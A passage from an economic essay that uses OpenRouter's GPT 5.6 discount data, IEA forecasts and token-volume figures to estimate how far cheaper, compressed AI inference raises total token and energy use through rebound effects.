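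OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the promotion with average daily use from 8 to 26 July. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its figures. The change in spending is the ratio of new to old token use multiplied by the ratio of new to old price. The elasticity is the logarithm of the token ratio divided by the logarithm of the old price over the new one.

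| Model | Price cut | Tokens used | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.88 |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.14 |
| Sol | none | 1.11 times | 1.11 times | |

Sol is a rough control, since OpenAI released it on the same day and did not discount it until 17 August. Dividing the other models' growth by Sol's lowers the elasticities only slightly, to 1.77 and 1.09. The calculation ignores the first three days of the promotion, when the discount was only 50 per cent.

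Customers clearly responded to the price, and their total spending on the two models rose. That would imply backfire if all the extra tokens were new and energy per token had fallen as much as the price, but neither is likely.

Terra and Luna's share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. Other developers' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so roughly three quarters of the gain came from rival firms. A customer who switches from a rival's model to Luna increases Luna's token count but not necessarily total use.

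The shares do not prove that customers switched, however. If every other model had kept its earlier volume, rivals' combined share would still have fallen by about 6.6 points because the total would have grown. OpenRouter reports that use of models from outside OpenAI rose gently, although use of Anthropic's models did not. Some of those models might have grown faster without the discounts. The published figures can't separate new use from switching, and they are consistent with a large amount of either.

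Some of the new token use on OpenRouter may also have moved there from other sellers. OpenAI's list-price cuts also applied on Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). Only the additional 50 per cent discount was specific to OpenRouter. A company that already used Luna elsewhere could halve its bill by sending the same requests through OpenRouter, which would raise OpenRouter's token count without changing total use worldwide.

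The timing makes the elasticities even less reliable. The models were less than three weeks old when the promotion began, and the comparison period includes the day before their release. Many customers would have tried them without the discount. Sol's modest growth suggests that newness alone did not cause the jump, but developers may adopt a flagship model faster than a cheap one. A temporary sale also encourages people to run experiments and large jobs early, before the price goes up.

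The method can be checked against what happened after the promotion. When the extra discount ended, the price of both models doubled, yet average daily use over the next six days was 1.38 times as high as during the promotion. The same formula would then imply that a higher price makes people buy more. In a later post on X, OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", or very large customers. Of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the discounted models, about 32 per cent kept using them, and 18 per cent used them at least as heavily. If a few customers can raise total use even when the price doubles, they could also have produced part of the earlier surge.

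The price also fell much further than OpenAI's reported efficiency gains can explain. OpenAI says better low-level software cut the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent, and other experiments made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. If these gains are separate, together they lower the cost per token by about 30 per cent. Luna's list price fell by 80 per cent, and the OpenRouter promotion halved the remaining price. Other savings may explain part of the difference, but Axios also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

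The effect on energy use depends on how many tokens were added and which models they replaced. If Luna's energy per token had fallen by as much as 30 per cent, running 13.8 times as many tokens would still take nearly 10 times as much energy. But if many of those tokens replaced ones from larger models, total energy use could have fallen. The case is good evidence that developers respond to prices, but it is weak evidence about electricity use because OpenRouter published no energy data.

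### What the elasticities imply for compression

The last column compares the estimates by showing how total energy use would change under each one if compression cut both the energy and the price of a token by 30 per cent. That cut is within the range that researchers have measured in production software.

| Source | Comparison | Elasticity | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | different models | 0.05–0.07 | 28–29% lower |
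| Anthropic | similar tasks with different costs | 0.29 | 22% lower |
| *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* | rented cloud computers | 0.5–0.94 | 2–16% lower |
| Lisk | groups of models | 0.78 | 8% lower |
| Demirer and colleagues | hosts of the same model | 1.11 | 4% higher |
| OpenRouter | Luna before and during the discount | 1.14 | 5% higher |
| OpenRouter | Terra before and during the discount | 1.88 | 37% higher |

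All three estimates above one come from cases where customers could easily switch from a close substitute. The response of the whole market is therefore probably below one in the short run, so extra use would cancel only part of the energy saving. The saving would be larger if the price fell by less than the energy needed for the same work, and smaller if it fell by more.

Simulated results do not belong in this table. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* presents its elasticity of 1.42 as confirmation that demand for AI is unsatisfied, but the figure follows from the behaviour assumed in the simulation. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) is more cautious. It lists quantization among the savings that make new uses of agents affordable, and describes falling prices and rising use as "consistent with" a rebound like the one Jevons described.

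### Electricity use and the forecasts

Data centres' total electricity use has risen quickly while the energy needed for each task has fallen. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, up 17 per cent. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent, while global electricity demand grew by 3 per cent. Over the same period, major AI companies reported that their active users had tripled and their revenue had grown fivefold.

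If those companies are typical, electricity use at AI-focused sites fell by about half per user and by 70 per cent per dollar of revenue. These ratios are rough because the sites also train models and serve other companies. They show that efficiency gains and rapid growth happened together, but not that one caused the other.

The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030 in its central forecast, the Base Case. AI-focused sites would account for around 465 TWh of this, three times as much as in 2025. The way the IEA calculates such forecasts makes them unsuitable as evidence that efficiency will fail to reduce energy use, although people sometimes treat them that way.

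Like the IEA's estimate of current use, the forecast starts with server shipments. Most of the projected growth comes from accelerators, whose annual shipments rise by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. Software savings therefore do not directly lower the forecast, even if they reduce the energy used for every answer. If a company compresses its models and each server produces 25 per cent more tokens, the forecast changes only if that company or someone else orders fewer servers as a result.

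The IEA also has a High Efficiency Case, in which companies choose smaller models for suitable tasks, keep making models more efficient, and possibly run more of them on users' own devices. It assumes the same demand for AI and digital services as the Base Case, so it shows what efficiency could save if there were no rebound, meaning no extra use in response to the gains. The IEA says that efficiency gains are encouraging wider adoption, and mentions the Jevons paradox, but it does not estimate the size of this effect in either case or elsewhere in the report.

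Chip shortages may temporarily make rebound unusually high. The IEA reports that a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips could last until at least late 2027, and that current production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year. Companies that cannot buy enough servers are likely to fill any capacity that compression frees, as they would at a site with a fixed power supply. Once supply catches up, the same compression could lead companies to order fewer servers, a saving that data from the shortage would not show.

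### Token volumes and what people pay

The number of tokens has grown far faster than electricity use. Google's business customers used 7 billion tokens a minute through its programming interface in the third quarter of 2025 and over 10 billion in the fourth, according to company figures quoted by Tunguz, a venture capitalist. A year after the first figure, the rate was nearly 32 billion, about 4.6 times as high and up 40 per cent in three months, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

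These figures cover only one part of Google's business. At the latest rate, the interface would process about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month. Across all its products, Google processed 3.2 quadrillion a month in May 2026, and Borri and colleagues put the total for all companies at 5 to 7 quadrillion.

Energy use may not have risen fourfold along with tokens, because the mix of tokens has changed. On OpenRouter, the share of tokens from requests in which a model calls outside tools rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026. Borri and colleagues also found that tokens reread from a cache had grown to around two fifths to a half of the total. Reread tokens probably take much less energy than newly processed ones.

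Prices are an equally poor guide to efficiency. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of a million input tokens fell 600-fold in under six years, from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It finds that the trend changed in May 2024, after which competition between companies lowered prices more than technology did. Crediting the whole decline to efficiency would therefore exaggerate both the energy saved and the use that efficiency caused.

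The prices people paid were much steadier. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens throughout 2025. Older capabilities kept getting cheaper, but customers moved to better models and used more tokens. This fits the street-lighting pattern, in which people use an efficiency gain to get higher quality, but it also fits a market in which people simply wanted the new models more.

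Price cuts probably don't explain most of the growth in Lisk's data. Weekly use of the models in the study rose from 3.23 trillion tokens to 9.89 trillion between August 2025 and February 2026, although the listed prices of individual models barely changed. New models that offered more for the same price may explain part of the increase, and the number of models in regular use rose from 31 to 51. Other possible causes include more customers, wider use of agents, and products that developers had started building months earlier.

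Better models may have caused much of this growth, but this is also hard to show. Demirer and colleagues marked the dates of major releases on a chart of OpenRouter's total volume and saw steady growth with few unusual jumps. The exception was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. However, a release can also increase use gradually, as developers test the model and build it into their software, and a chart of daily totals would not show that effect.

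### How much growth compression could explain

A rough upper estimate for Google's business customers assumes that compression cut the cost of a token by 30 per cent within that year and that Google passed on the whole saving. There is no evidence for either assumption. Many companies already ran their models in 8 bits, and a switch from 16 bits to 8 or 4 can happen only once. The table shows how much of the 4.6-fold rise such a price cut would explain.

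| Elasticity | Growth from a 30% price cut | Growth left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 1.1 times | 4.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 1.11 | 1.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.88 | 2.0 times | 2.3 times |

Even with the highest estimate from the GPT-5.6 discounts, use would have more than doubled for other reasons. Compression also accounts for only a small share of the efficiency gains. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If compression cut it by 30 per cent in one of those years, other improvements must have cut it at least sevenfold.

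The strongest case for a larger effect is that lower prices allow uses that were too expensive before. Hausfather recorded eight weeks of heavy agent use, which came to 3.2 billion tokens and would cost about $970 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices. OpenRouter customers paid about $34 per million tokens for GPT-4, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. At that price, the same tokens would have cost about $109,000, and hardly anybody would have bought them. Short-run elasticities cannot capture a change like this because they measure small changes in existing use.

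Compression contributed modestly to the price decline. A 30 per cent cut would have lowered the $109,000 to about $76,000, which is still more than nearly everyone could pay. Heavy agent use became affordable only through the combined effect of many improvements and competition. How much of the new use to credit to each is partly arbitrary, because the price would have taken longer to fall far enough if any one had been missing.

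The effect of cheaper inference on investment is also hard to isolate. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026. Lower serving costs make such investments more attractive, but so do better models, rising revenue and the fear of falling behind competitors. The companies have not published estimates of how much less they would have built if their models had been less efficient.

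The available data can't test premise 3 because they lack that comparison. Past sales records rarely provide it, because companies set prices with their customers' demand in mind. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) recommends that a seller offer randomly chosen prices for a time, so that differences in use between groups of customers reflect the price. The seller would also have to record whether customers saw the offer, and avoid length limits that cut answers short and hide how much people wanted to use.

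Such an experiment would measure rebound only if the seller also recorded energy use and checked whether customers had moved work from other companies. It would have to run for many months to include new products. A shorter experiment could at least replace the wide range of elasticities with a reliable figure for existing customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell enough tokens to run such an experiment, but none appears to have published one.
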